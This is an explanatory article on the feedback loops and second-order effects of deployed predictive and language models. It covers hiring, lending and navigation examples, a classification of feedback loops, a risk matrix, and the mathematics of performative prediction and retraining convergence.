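# Second-order and long-run effects of deployed AI models: how to foresee, measure and limit them

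## What second-order effects are and why a content check misses them

The second-order effects of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the changes in behaviour, institutions or data that follow when people respond to its outputs. For example, a bank changes its terms because of a credit score, or drivers leave the highway because an app shows them a shortcut. Such changes can do harm even when no single output is offensive, false or illegal, so a test that checks outputs one at a time is unlikely to catch the harm.

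On 19 April 2023 Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short-term work, gave some of its paying members a button that writes a cover letter tailored to any job advertisement. The letters are polite, and we can assume for this example that each is also accurate about the worker who sends it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) followed 5.8 million applications for jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from three months before the launch to five months after it. Before the launch, workers whose letters closely matched the advertisement got more callbacks. Afterwards, the link between a close match and callbacks weakened by 52%. It weakened most for letters written with the tool, but it also weakened by 36% for letters written without the tool, though some of those writers may have used ChatGPT instead. Employers relied more on the platform's reputation score,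 which summarizes a worker's past reviews.

The first-order effect is what an output does to the person who receives it or is judged by it. In this case, the worker gets a better letter. The second-order effect is the change people make in response. Here, employers discount letters and look at reputation. A third-order effect is what that change does to others, including later models. On Freelancer.com, it would hurt newcomers, who have no reviews and could no longer make up for that with a careful letter. Cui and colleagues raise this possibility but did not measure it.

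It is harder to say whether the market as a whole got worse. Over those months the study found no change in wages, in the share of jobs that employers filled or in the share that workers completed. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) reach a more pessimistic estimate for coding jobs on the same platform. They argue that letters used to matter because abler workers could write a well-fitted one with less effort, so employers could learn something about the writer from it. They estimated a model of hiring on data from before AI writing tools spread, then simulated the same market with letters that carry no information. In the simulation, employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, while the combined gain to workers and employers falls by only 1%. This is an extreme case, since real employers still had some use for letters.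 The two studies are compatible, because the number of jobs filled can stay flat while work moves from abler people to less able ones. If the simulation is roughly right, particular workers are harmed a lot even though the total harm is small.

### What a model is and what deployment adds

A predictive model is a formula that takes facts about a case and returns a number or a category. Given an applicant's income and payment history, for example, it might return a probability of default. During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs closely match the known outcomes of past cases. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is trained in a similar way to predict the next fragment of text. Developers then train it further to give answers that people rate highly. Retraining means fitting a model again on data that people generated while an earlier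 version was in use.

People act on a deployed model's outputs. Ordinary training assumes that the data come from a fixed source, but Fybish and Susnjak (2025) point out in their research review, *When Predictions Shape Reality*, that acting on predictions breaks this assumption. The clearest everyday example is a recommender, the software that picks the next video or product. It is trained on users' choices, its suggestions influence their next choices, and those choices go into the next round of training, creating a feedback loop.

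Librarians and television advertisements influenced people's choices long before recommender systems existed. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human-AI coevolution* that recommenders influence far more people at once and tailor suggestions more closely to each person, and that companies can quickly retrain them on detailed records of users' responses.

### Predictions that change their own outcome

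Suppose a bank's model rates an applicant as a bad risk and the bank charges a high interest rate to cover itself. The higher payments strain the borrower's budget, and the borrower defaults. The prediction was self-fulfilling because it made the default more likely.

Bank records alone cannot show how much default the interest rate itself causes, because the people who pay high rates are mostly those the bank already thought risky. Assigning rates at random avoids this problem, and a Mexican bank did so from 2007 to 2009 for 144,000 credit-card holders, at rates from 15% to 45%. Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (2025) found in *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* that the lowest rate cut default by 2.5 percentage points compared with the highest, from a base of 19%. Regulators at the central bank had guessed 8.6 points. The rate made no difference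 for the newest borrowers, and losing a job raised default seven times as much as the higher rate did over a comparable period.

An earlier experiment in South Africa separated the effect of loan terms on repayment from the effect of who chose to borrow. The lender mailed offers at random rates to about 58,000 former clients, then unexpectedly gave some of those who accepted a lower rate than they had agreed to. Any difference in repayment between people who had accepted the same offer must come from the terms they ended up with. Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, estimate that perhaps 13% to 21% of default was due to the incentives those terms created, and call the estimate rough.

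The textbook story is therefore partly true. Suppose a score with no predictive value labels one of two similar groups of borrowers risky, and the bank charges that group 45% interest and the other 15%. On the Mexican figures, about 19 in every 100 borrowers in the high-rate group would default, compared with 16 or 17 in the other. The score would appear slightly predictive, and a model retrained on those records would learn a difference in risk that the bank's own pricing had caused.

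A route forecast can do the opposite and make its own outcome less likely, which is called a self-negating prediction. An app predicts that a side road will be clear and sends drivers down it, and if enough of them follow, the road fills. Leonia, a New Jersey town of about 9,200 people beside the George Washington Bridge, had a severe case of this. More than 2,000 vehicles often came through from just one of three highway exits, according to the South China Morning Post's *Little town near New York shuts its streets*. One resident told CBS News, in *Communities fight back against congestion-causing traffic apps*, that it sometimes took 10 or 15 minutes to get out of the driveway. In 2018 the town closed its side streets to non-residents at rush hour, with fines of $200, and within months the traffic had moved back to the main roads, according to the public broadcaster BTPM (2018).

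A navigation app's effect on traffic and emissions depends on how many drivers follow it. In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome and raised the share of drivers who follow a navigation service from none to all. At full adoption, traffic used up to 14% fewer stretches of road. In heavy traffic in Rome, routes from Bing Maps cut carbon dioxide emissions most when a fifth of drivers followed them. At higher adoption the reduction disappeared, and emissions rose as much as 9% above the level with no app. In Milan, however, Google Maps and TomTom still cut emissions by around a fifth when everyone used them. The simulated apps relied on typical traffic conditions and could not react to a jam they had just caused, so a live service might do better.

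### What a content check can and cannot see

A content check tests a single output or training text for offensive, false or illegal material. Checks on individual outputs are worth having. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, linked 89 of a random sample of 200 reported AI incidents to errors, malfunctions or bias, some of which a test of outputs could in principle find. Hoffmann also describes "integration harm", in which a system works as intended and nobody attacks or misuses it, but it still has a bad effect on its surroundings. Integration harm usually involves repetition, scale, other people's responses or time, none of which a content check can detect.

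Repetition matters because a fault may be visible only in the total. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to catch people who had sat an English test in someone else's place, and over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings. A reviewer checking a single flagged recording would see a plausible accusation. Counting the flags would have shown that something was wrong, but by Hoffmann's account nobody counted them, and the British government cancelled visas based on the results.

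The routes in Rome cause trouble because of how many people follow them. The instruction on a driver's screen may be identical whether a fifth of the city follows the app or everyone does, so someone reading it would find nothing to object to in either case.

The people harmed may also never use the model. Chicago's police adopted ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, and it eventually sent officers out about 70 times a day. A 2024 evaluation found that officers then reached emergency callers later and were less likely to make an arrest. An alert can be correct about a gunshot and still take a patrol car away from someone who has dialled 911. To detect that harm, evaluators have to check response times for calls unrelated to the system.

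A check before release also happens too early to capture how people respond to the model. Fybish and Susnjak note that the effects of a feedback loop may show only after a model has been in use for a while. Logging incidents after release is of limited help because some harms are gradual. When a student slowly stops practising a skill, or a friendship weakens because of an AI companion, there is no single event to log. Hoffmann leaves harms of this kind out of the study because they so rarely reach a database.

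### Morgenstern, Merton and Goodhart

Economists worried about this long before machine learning. In 1928 the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible in principle, because any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". He compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty trying to guess what the other will do, when each guess changes the other's best move (recounted in Friedman 2014, *Fortune Tellers*, a history of the early forecasters).

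In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that Morgenstern went too far, because a published forecast can in principle come true even though people react to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) retell the argument in *Performative Prediction*. Suppose a forecast of 20 minutes attracts so many drivers that the trip takes 40, while a forecast of 40 minutes puts off so many that it takes 20. If the real travel time changes smoothly with the forecast, some forecast in between must be right, but its accuracy does not help the people who live along the road.

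The American sociologist Robert Merton addressed the wider question in a 1936 article on the unanticipated consequences of social action. *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) summarises his list of causes, which includes ignorance, error, public predictions and the "imperious immediacy" of interests, meaning that people want one result so badly that they don't consider the others. Something similar happened at Starbucks with software that matched staff shifts to expected customers. Hoffmann reports that the software served the chain's aim of saving money but left workers with hours that varied widely and schedules that changed at short notice.

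People in technology most readily cite Goodhart's law here. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The cover letters are a good example. Employers had treated a close match as a sign of ability, but it became much less useful as a sign once workers could produce it with a click.

Performativity is a different and broader idea. It is the causal influence of a prediction on the thing it predicts, and it can happen without anyone gaming a measure. The borrower who defaults at 45% is not trying to fool the score, and the drivers in Leonia were following directions. If people are gaming a measure, one that is harder to fake may help, and employers on Freelancer.com were looking for roughly that in the reputation score. But a credit score that is harder to fake would not help a borrower whose trouble comes from the interest rate.

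### Effects that people want

Some second-order effects are the reason for building the model, so the task is to find and judge them rather than eliminate them all. Hospitals predict which patients are likely to return soon after discharge so that staff can follow up and keep them well. If the follow-up works, the prediction turns out wrong, which is the intended result. Fybish and Susnjak contrast this with models that predict death. A high score may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies and the prediction is recorded as correct. An evaluation based only on accuracy would therefore rate the readmission model as worse because its predictions helped prevent readmissions.

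Researchers disagree about what to do with this influence. Some think it could be beneficial and want to use it, while others want to model people's reactions and correct for them. Khosrowi, whose work the same review discusses, accepts neither position because the first may let the modeller's values damage the credibility of the predictions, and the second may give up benefits.

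## Tracing how a model's outputs change its surroundings

An assessment starts by drawing the path from the model's output to the decision someone makes with it, then to the people affected and the data they leave behind. If anyone will use those data to retrain or check the model, the path becomes a loop. For a credit score, the loop runs from the score to the interest rate, to a recorded default, and back to the next version of the score.

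### Where a loop can enter

A decision can change several points along this path. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five, and these five covered every example in the 27 papers it reviewed.

In a sampling loop, the system's decisions change which people it collects data from. Voice assistants work less well for people with a foreign accent, so some of those people may stop using them. The developers then collect recordings mostly from native speakers, and the next version may work even less well for people with a foreign accent.

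In an individual loop, the model's decision changes the person, as when a news recommender keeps showing someone one side of an issue and their opinion shifts. In a feature loop, the decision changes only the person's recorded data. For example, a borrower who receives a loan and repays it gets a higher credit score, even if they are no better at managing money than before. The difference matters for choosing a remedy, because better measurement can correct a misleading record but can't reverse a change in someone's opinion.

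In an outcome loop, the decision changes the result the model was predicting, as high interest rates did for some of the Mexican cardholders. In the fifth kind, the machine-learning model loop, decisions determine which cases enter the training data. For example, an employer learns how well people work only if it hires them, and police record more crime where they patrol.

A loop is adversarial when people react strategically to get a better decision, even if they mean no harm. A student who drills for a college admissions test may raise their score without becoming better prepared for college, which is an adversarial feature loop. If the student learns more mathematics, it is an adversarial individual loop, although the college may see the same higher score in both cases.

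Pagan and colleagues also simulated the loops one at a time on a platform with 1,000 users in two groups. In the sampling simulation, users left if the platform recommended nothing to them, and newcomers tended to resemble those who stayed. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89. In the feature simulation, the platform at first underestimated one group's interest, but the error disappeared as it recorded more clicks. The results follow from the rules the researchers chose, but they show that a loop can also correct a bias.

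### Reinforcing and damping loops

A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, while a damping loop counteracts it. Engineers call these positive and negative feedback, which is confusing because positive feedback can be harmful and negative feedback useful. The credit score is part of a reinforcing loop because the extra defaults worsen later scores for similar borrowers. A navigation app with live traffic data is part of a damping loop because a side road becomes less attractive to the next driver as it fills up.

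We can't tell from these labels where a loop will end up. The credit loop levels off once the bank charges the highest rate it can. If traffic reports arrive late, the navigation app could keep sending everyone to the side road and then back. Pagan and colleagues therefore prefer to ask whether the system settles and, if so, whether the result is desirable.

A feedback loop may be harmful even when the model's error is falling. Suppose a model estimates house prices, buyers pay roughly what it suggests, and those sales go into its training data. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) shows that when a model is repeatedly retrained this way, its errors can grow without limit or shrink towards zero, and confirms both patterns on synthetic data. When the errors shrink, the model may look more accurate simply because it is increasingly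 predicting its own earlier advice.

### Loops that run through the outside world

Some loops involve two systems that never exchange data directly. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues) calls these hidden feedback loops. In one example, two investment companies each use a model to predict share prices. A bug in one model changes what that company buys, which can move prices and so change the other model's predictions. Each company could inspect its own software thoroughly and still miss the loop.

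### A map for a model that ranks job applications

In a hypothetical example, a large company uses a language model to score job applications and write a sentence about each. A recruiter sees the applications ranked by score and chooses whom to interview. The company records how its new employees perform, and the vendor retrains the model on those records once a year. The model has passed its content check and never writes anything offensive.

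| Order of effect | Arrow on the map | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| First | Application to ranking | Scores for applications that differ only in a name or another sign of identity |
| First | Ranking to recruiter's choice | Choices with the ranking and, for some vacancies picked at random, without it |
| Second | Use of the model to who applies | Each group's rate of starting and finishing applications, before and after launch |
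| Second | Use of the model to how people write | Changes in the text, and whether it still helps to identify good workers |
| Second | Recruiter's choice to company records | Performance of some low-ranked applicants whom the company hires anyway |
| Third | Records to next year's model | Old and new models' rankings of the same applicants, checked against later performance |
| Third | New employees to the rest of the company | Who reaches senior posts, and what they decide there |
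| Third | Applicants' writing tools to ranking, and back | Interview rates by writing tool, and whether applicants switch tools |

The company can test the first arrow before release. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions with the same work history, education and skills but different signs of gender and ethnicity. All five models estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, with gaps ranging from 0.98% to 2.82%.

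Part of the gap came from adjectives, because the male versions used words like "decisive" and the female ones words like "empathetic". When the adjectives were identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to play an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to play a senior expert. The models included older ones such as GPT-3.5, and Keita and colleagues cite other studies in which models favoured women, so a company needs to test its own model on its own task.

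Companies often rely on the recruiter to catch this kind of bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates for interview, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants followed them about 90% of the time. The participants were online volunteers rather than company recruiters, though previous hiring experience made no clear difference. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that outsiders can rarely get real hiring data. The company in our example, however, already has the data it needs for the test.

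The second-order effects are harder to guess. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, reports two field experiments on recruitment in technology. Using AI to evaluate applicants narrowed the gap between men's and women's rates of finishing an application, apparently because women expected less bias from AI than from human evaluators. One might have expected the AI to deter women instead. In some cases women's share of the top applicants more than doubled. The tool would have had to be substantially biased against women to reduce gender diversity overall. A helpful second-order effect could therefore outweigh a harmful first-order one, so the company has to measure both.

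Applicants may also rewrite their applications to suit the model, and the company's records will gradually fill with people the model ranked highly. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compares two kinds of screening algorithm using recruiting data from a Fortune 500 company. The conventional one chose candidates who were more likely to be hired, but far fewer of them were Black or Hispanic. The other gave extra credit to candidates whose potential was uncertain, so that the company could learn about them. It chose better and more diverse candidates than the company's existing practice did.

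There is much less evidence about third-order effects. Fybish and Susnjak list the long-run social effects of hiring models as a question for future research. A hiring model might change who runs the company that uses it. According to *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), language models that screen résumés can favour candidates who express trust in AI over equally qualified candidates who don't. The study finds that this can change who sits on decision-making bodies and, through that, what those bodies delegate to AI.

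The last row of the table is a possible hidden loop. Applicants write with one company's model and employers screen with another's, and the application is the only link between the two. For *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), Pagan, Ebling and colleagues had eleven models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine of those models score the letters. In the worst combination, the choice of writing model alone pushed out about 1.8 of every 25 strong candidates. In the simulations in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025), applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

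Both studies looked at a single round of hiring. For a feedback loop to form, applicants would have to notice which tools work and switch to them, changing the text the screening model receives. Xu and colleagues suggest that the favoured style could become entrenched this way, but did not measure it.

### Rating the strength and impact of the loop

A company with dozens of models can't study all of them this closely. Fybish and Susnjak offer a matrix for deciding which need the most attention. It rates each model's performative strength and performative impact as low, medium or high. Performative strength is how much deploying the model changes the data that it later trains on or that people later use to evaluate it. Performative impact is how serious the consequences of that change are, good or bad. The nine examples are theirs.

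| | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low strength | Earthquake aftershock forecast | Shop's forecast of demand | One-time exploit of a market |
| Medium strength | Music recommendations | Online shop's recommendations | Risk score for bail |
| High strength | Computer-controlled game characters | Surge pricing for rides | Credit score |

Impact here means only the consequences of the model's influence on what it predicts. A hurricane forecast may save thousands of lives, but its performative impact is negligible because the forecast doesn't affect the hurricane.

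Fybish and Susnjak then group the cells into three zones. When strength is low and impact is low or medium, they recommend ordinary monitoring for changes in the data. When impact is low but strength is medium or high, they consider automatic retraining acceptable. Whenever impact is high, they want people to oversee the model and redesign it if necessary, and they warn against retraining it automatically.

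For the hiring model, the closest example is the bail score, which they rate as medium in strength because a judge makes the final decision. A recruiter has a similar role. But if recruiters follow the ranking as closely as the volunteers did in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, a high strength rating would be more realistic. A medium impact rating seems reasonable for one small employer, since rejected applicants can apply elsewhere. The impact rating should be high for a dominant local employer, or for a model that many employers share.

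This choice matters because a high rating puts the model in the zone that calls for human oversight. A medium rating leaves it outside all three zones, which do not cover medium impact combined with medium or high strength, although the matrix suggests a technical method for each example in those cells. Fybish and Susnjak acknowledge that placing a model is subjective, and they give no numerical cut-offs. A company could reduce the temptation to choose the convenient rating by setting its own cut-offs before anyone sees the results.

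The matrix also leaves out some ordinary discrimination. If the model undervalues women and nobody changes their behaviour in response, it still harms women even though its performative impact may be low, so the company still needs the matched-application test.

### How these maps go wrong

The people who draw a map usually know the model's intended users best, so they can easily leave out everyone else. They may also miss other software. Sculley and colleagues describe "undeclared consumers", systems that read a model's predictions from a file or log without the model's owners knowing. For instance, the hiring company might store each applicant's score, and another team might later use it to set starting salaries. The ranking would then affect pay, which could perhaps affect who stays. Restricting access to the scores would force the other team to ask first, and someone could then add that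 team to the map.

An arrow is also easy to draw without evidence. Pagan and colleagues note in their 2023 classification that the existence of a loop depends on what one assumes the decision causes. The field experiments on women's applications show that a plausible assumption can get even the direction of an effect wrong. It helps to mark each arrow as measured in this company, measured elsewhere or guessed, and to spend the research budget on testing the guesses that would change the decision to deploy if they were wrong.

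Finally, many maps have no time scale. An outcome loop can act immediately, while a sampling loop takes effect only when the next group of people decides whether to apply. Employers on Freelancer.com changed how they used cover letters within five months, but a new employee may take ten years to reach a senior post. Sculley and colleagues warn that gradual loops are harder to detect, especially when developers rarely update the model. A three-month trial of the hiring model could show whether recruiters defer to the ranking, but it would end before the first retraining.

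## Calculating what happens when a model is retrained on data it has influenced

A branch of machine-learning theory can be used to calculate where a model will end up after several rounds of retraining, which a three-month trial can't show. The calculation requires an assumption about how people respond to predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues founded the field in *Performative Prediction* (2020), and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later surveyed it in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. The calculations also show how a model's error can fall while its effects on people get worse.

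### Stable models and optimal models

Ordinary training assumes a fixed source of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace that source with a distribution map, a function D that gives, for each model, the data that will appear once someone deploys it. D(θ) is the data that follow from using a model whose internal numbers are θ (theta). A bank's strict model and its lenient model would lead to different records of repayment, so D(θ) would differ between them.

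The performative risk of a model is its average error on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on the data D(θ)

The loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction, such as the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. Minimising the average loss is harder here than in ordinary training because changing θ changes both the predictions and the data.

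A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all available models. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data it produces itself, so retraining returns the same model. The optimal model and a stable model can be different. A company can test for stability by gathering data while its model is in use, fitting a new model to them and checking whether the new one has a lower error. Optimality is much harder to establish, since nobody has the data that the other models would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data gathered while a stable model is in use always show it to be the best fit, even if a better model exists.

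### A worked example

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. The same formulas can describe an imagined lender with two equally large groups of borrowers. With no model in use, 70% of group A and 30% of group B repay their loans.

The lender's model contains a single number, θ. It predicts a repayment rate of 0.5 + θ for group A and 0.5 − θ for group B. The predictions affect the terms of the loans, and the terms affect repayment, so the actual rates become:

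- group A: 0.5 + μ + εθ
- group B: 0.5 − μ − εθ

Here μ (mu), the difference that exists without the model, is 0.2, and ε (epsilon), the strength of the model's influence, is 0.25. If the predicted rate for a group rises by four percentage points, the actual rate rises by one.

The lender first fits the model to old data and gets θ = 0.2, which describes those data perfectly. But once the lender uses the model, repayment rises to 75% in group A and falls to 25% in group B. Retraining on the new records gives 0.25, and retraining again gives 0.2625. The sequence approaches the stable model, μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.267. The optimal model is μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.4.

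| Model | θ | Predicted repayment, A and B | Actual repayment, A and B | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70% and 30% | – |
| First fit | 0.2 | 70% and 30% | 75% and 25% | 0.190 |
| Second fit | 0.25 | 75% and 25% | 76.25% and 23.75% | 0.181 |
| Third fit | 0.2625 | 76.25% and 23.75% | 76.6% and 23.4% | 0.179 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 76.7% and 23.3% | 76.7% and 23.3% | 0.179 |
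| Optimal | 0.4 | 90% and 10% | 80% and 20% | 0.170 |

The optimal model's predictions are wrong by ten percentage points for both groups, whereas the stable model's are exactly right on average. The optimal model still has the lower error because it changes how many borrowers repay. Each member's behaviour is easier to predict when 80% of a group repay than when 76.7% do, and this reduces the error by more than the exaggerated predictions add to it. In group B, the optimal model causes ten more borrowers in every hundred to default than would have without a model.

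Retraining would not lead the lender to this model. If the lender deployed θ = 0.4, the next round would give 0.3, and later rounds would return to 0.267. But a company that tried several versions in separate cities and kept the one with the lowest error after release would be searching for the optimal model, even if no one intended to influence borrowers.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use this to distinguish two ways of getting a low error. If φ (phi) is the model currently in use and θ is its possible replacement, then:

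PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + (Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)))

Risk is average loss, calculated first on current data and then on the data the new model would bring about. The first term measures learning, or how well the new model describes people as they are. The term in brackets measures steering, the change in error from changing people or outcomes.

Suppose the lender replaces the stable model with the optimal one. On current borrowers, the new model has an error of 0.197, compared with 0.179 for the old one. Steering then lowers the error by 0.027, to 0.170, so the whole improvement comes from steering.

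Ordinary retraining can also benefit from steering, even when nobody is trying to steer. The first model had an error of 0.21 on the old data, the lowest possible at the time. Its error fell to 0.190 after release, and retraining lowered it to 0.181 and then 0.179. The underlying difference between the groups was 0.2 throughout, but each new fit captured the extra gap that the previous model had opened. A manager who saw only the error figures would wrongly think that the model was learning more about borrowers.

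A rising error can be equally misleading. If the lender gives more support to borrowers with a low predicted rate, so that ε is −0.25, retraining settles at θ = 0.16, with 66% of group A and 34% of group B repaying. The gap narrows from 40 points to 32, but the error rises from 0.21 to 0.224 because the borrowers have become harder to tell apart. Someone who chose between the two lending policies by error alone would pick the one that widens the gap.

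So an evaluator has to examine the outcomes for each group as well as the model's error. The evaluator also needs separate measurements of how far a company can steer people, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss as performative power.

### When retraining settles down

The lender's retraining converged quickly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this happens whenever people respond weakly enough to the model, and they define "weakly enough" using three quantities.

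- **Sensitivity (ε).** If two models differ by some amount, the data they produce differ by at most ε times that amount. The measure of difference between datasets is the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to rearrange one into the other, counting how much data has to move and how far.
- **Strong convexity (γ, gamma).** The graph of the loss against the model's numbers is a bowl with a curvature of at least γ, so it has a definite lowest point.
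- **Smoothness (L).** The slope of that graph changes by at most L times any change in the model or the data, which rules out sharp corners.

If ε < γ/L, retraining approaches a single stable model, whatever model it starts from. Writing θₛ for the stable model and θₜ for the model after t rounds:

‖θₜ − θₛ‖ ≤ (εL/γ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θₛ‖

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εL/γ. For the lender, γ and L are both 2, so the condition is that ε is below 1. The factor is 0.25, and the distances in the example do shrink by three quarters per round.

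The proof compares two different models before and after one round of retraining. If they start a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd, which can change the slope of the loss by at most Lεd. The loss is shaped like a bowl, and tilting a bowl moves its lowest point less when the bowl is more curved, so the two retrained models are at most Lεd/γ apart. If εL/γ is below 1, they are closer together than before. Since this holds for every pair of models, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeated retraining moves every starting model toward the same final model.

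Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. In their example of strong influence, the model tries to predict an outcome equal to 1 + εθ. If it starts at 0, repeated retraining moves it to 1, 2, 3 and so on forever when ε = 1, and to 1, 3, 7 and 15 when ε = 2.

The other failures can occur no matter how weakly the model influences its data. If the loss is a straight line instead of a bowl, the best model is at one end of the permitted range, and a tiny change in the data can send it to the other end. In the paper's example, retraining makes the model alternate between 1 and −1. A loss with a sharp corner can cause a similar swing.

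These are constructed worst cases, and a real system may settle even if it does not meet the condition. The same paper simulates loan applicants using 18,357 real credit records. The applicants adjust three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk, but their chance of default stays the same. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and never settled when they responded strongly. A second method, which adjusts the model in small steps, also settled at the weaker levels of response, even though none of the levels tested met the condition the researchers derived for it. Failing to meet the condition is therefore a reason to investigate, but doesn't show that retraining won't settle.

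How often developers should release a new version also depends on the strength of the response. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, releasing every small update works well when the response is weak. When it is stronger, developers reach the stable model sooner by collecting more data and refining the model privately between releases.

Another theorem in the 2020 paper bounds the distance between the stable and optimal models. The bound is proportional to ε, so when the model's influence is weak, a stable model has nearly the lowest possible error. This is reassuring for the lender, but it implies nothing about whether group B is better off.

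### When the model's influence is strong

Recommendations may influence people far more than the theorem allows. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can still settle if part of the outcome, which Hardt calls the stable signal, does not depend on the model. On a video platform, the signal might be a video's quality. The platform predicts how long people will watch each video and displays those with high predictions more prominently, which makes people watch them for longer.

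Let α (alpha) be the strength of the signal, β (beta) the strength of the model's influence and δ (delta) a penalty on large predictions that the developer chooses. Each round of retraining then follows this rule:

next prediction = (α × signal + β × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

If δ is 0, the next prediction equals the watch time that the current prediction produces. A positive δ pulls every prediction towards zero. Developers use such penalties, known as regularisation, mainly to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data, but here the penalty also weakens the feedback. If the size of β is less than 1 + δ, retraining converges, and the prediction approaches α/(1 + δ − β) times the signal. Otherwise, retraining converges from at most one starting point.

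In this example, α = 1 and β = 1.5, and watch time is in minutes above some baseline. Video A has a signal of 1 and video B, the better one, has a signal of 2. By accident, the first model predicts 10 for A and 0 for B. With no penalty, successive models predict 10, 16, 25 and 38.5 for A, and 0, 2, 5 and 9.5 for B. Both predictions grow without limit, and A's undeserved lead grows too.

With δ = 1, the predictions for A fall towards 2 and those for B rise towards 4. B is ahead after seven rounds and stays ahead. The ranking now reflects quality, even though the influence is still one and a half times as strong as the signal.

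However, at the end people watch A for 4 extra minutes and B for 8, twice what the model predicts. Hardt concludes that retraining recovers the direction of the signal, meaning the relative values, but not its absolute size. This may be good enough for ranking videos, but not for a bank that sets interest rates by the predicted probability of default, unless the bank corrects the scale afterwards.

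If only the ranking matters, a developer can instead rescale all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this recovers the signal's direction from almost any starting point, however strong the influence, as long as the influence is positive and equally strong for every item.

The recovery can be slow. Hardt gives the example of clicks that depend 90% on the platform's ranking and 10% on quality. With β = 0.9 and no penalty, each round of retraining removes a tenth of the remaining error, so removing 90% of the initial error takes 22 rounds. That may not matter to a platform that retrains every night, but an employer that retrains once a year would need 22 years.

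The result also holds only if the influence is equally strong for everything the model ranks. Hardt's more general formula lets it vary. Suppose one video has a signal of 1 and an influence of 0.5, perhaps because its thumbnail works especially well at the top of the page, while another has a signal of 1.5 and no influence. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 2 and 1.5, so the worse video stays ranked first permanently. A signal that doesn't depend on the model also isn't necessarily fair. In the lending example, the signal is the original gap between the groups, which past discrimination might have caused.

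### Estimating the influence from old versions

Under the same assumptions, a developer can calculate the strength of the influence from three successive versions of a model. The developer divides the second change by the first and multiplies the result by 1 + δ. The lender's first three fits were 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2625, so the changes were 0.05 and 0.0125. Their ratio is 0.25, the true value of ε. The lender could then calculate the stable model without any more retraining.

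This takes little effort, since it needs only old versions of the model, but it is easy to get wrong. Suppose that between the second and third fits the underlying difference between the groups grows from 0.2 to 0.22 because a factory closes. The third fit is then 0.2825, and the estimated influence is 0.65 instead of 0.25. Hardt notes that with this kind of drift the ratio no longer isolates the influence. Random error can also distort the estimate. With 1,000 borrowers per round, the typical sampling error in each fit would be about 0.013, as large as the change between the second and third fits would be without the drift.

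Calculating the stable model directly and deploying it can also be a mistake. In the video example with no penalty, a stable model exists, but it predicts −2 for A and −4 for B. It ranks the better video last, so the platform hides that video and the prediction comes true. Ordinary retraining would move away from this model after the smallest disturbance, but a developer who calculated it from a formula might deploy it. Whenever the estimated influence is above 1, the stable model needs checking against an independent measure of quality.

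### How well the theory fits real deployments

The original theory assumes that deploying a given model always leads to the same data, whatever model was in use before. In reality, people's responses build up over time. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) suggests that traffic may adjust to a navigation app within hours, while loan applicants may take years to learn how to respond to a new model.

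*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) therefore lets the new data depend on both the current model and the previous data. In one of its examples, the next outcome is 1 + ε × (previous outcome) + ε × (prediction). For positive ε, retraining converges in this example only if ε is below 0.5. The limit would be 1 if the next outcome didn't depend on the previous one.

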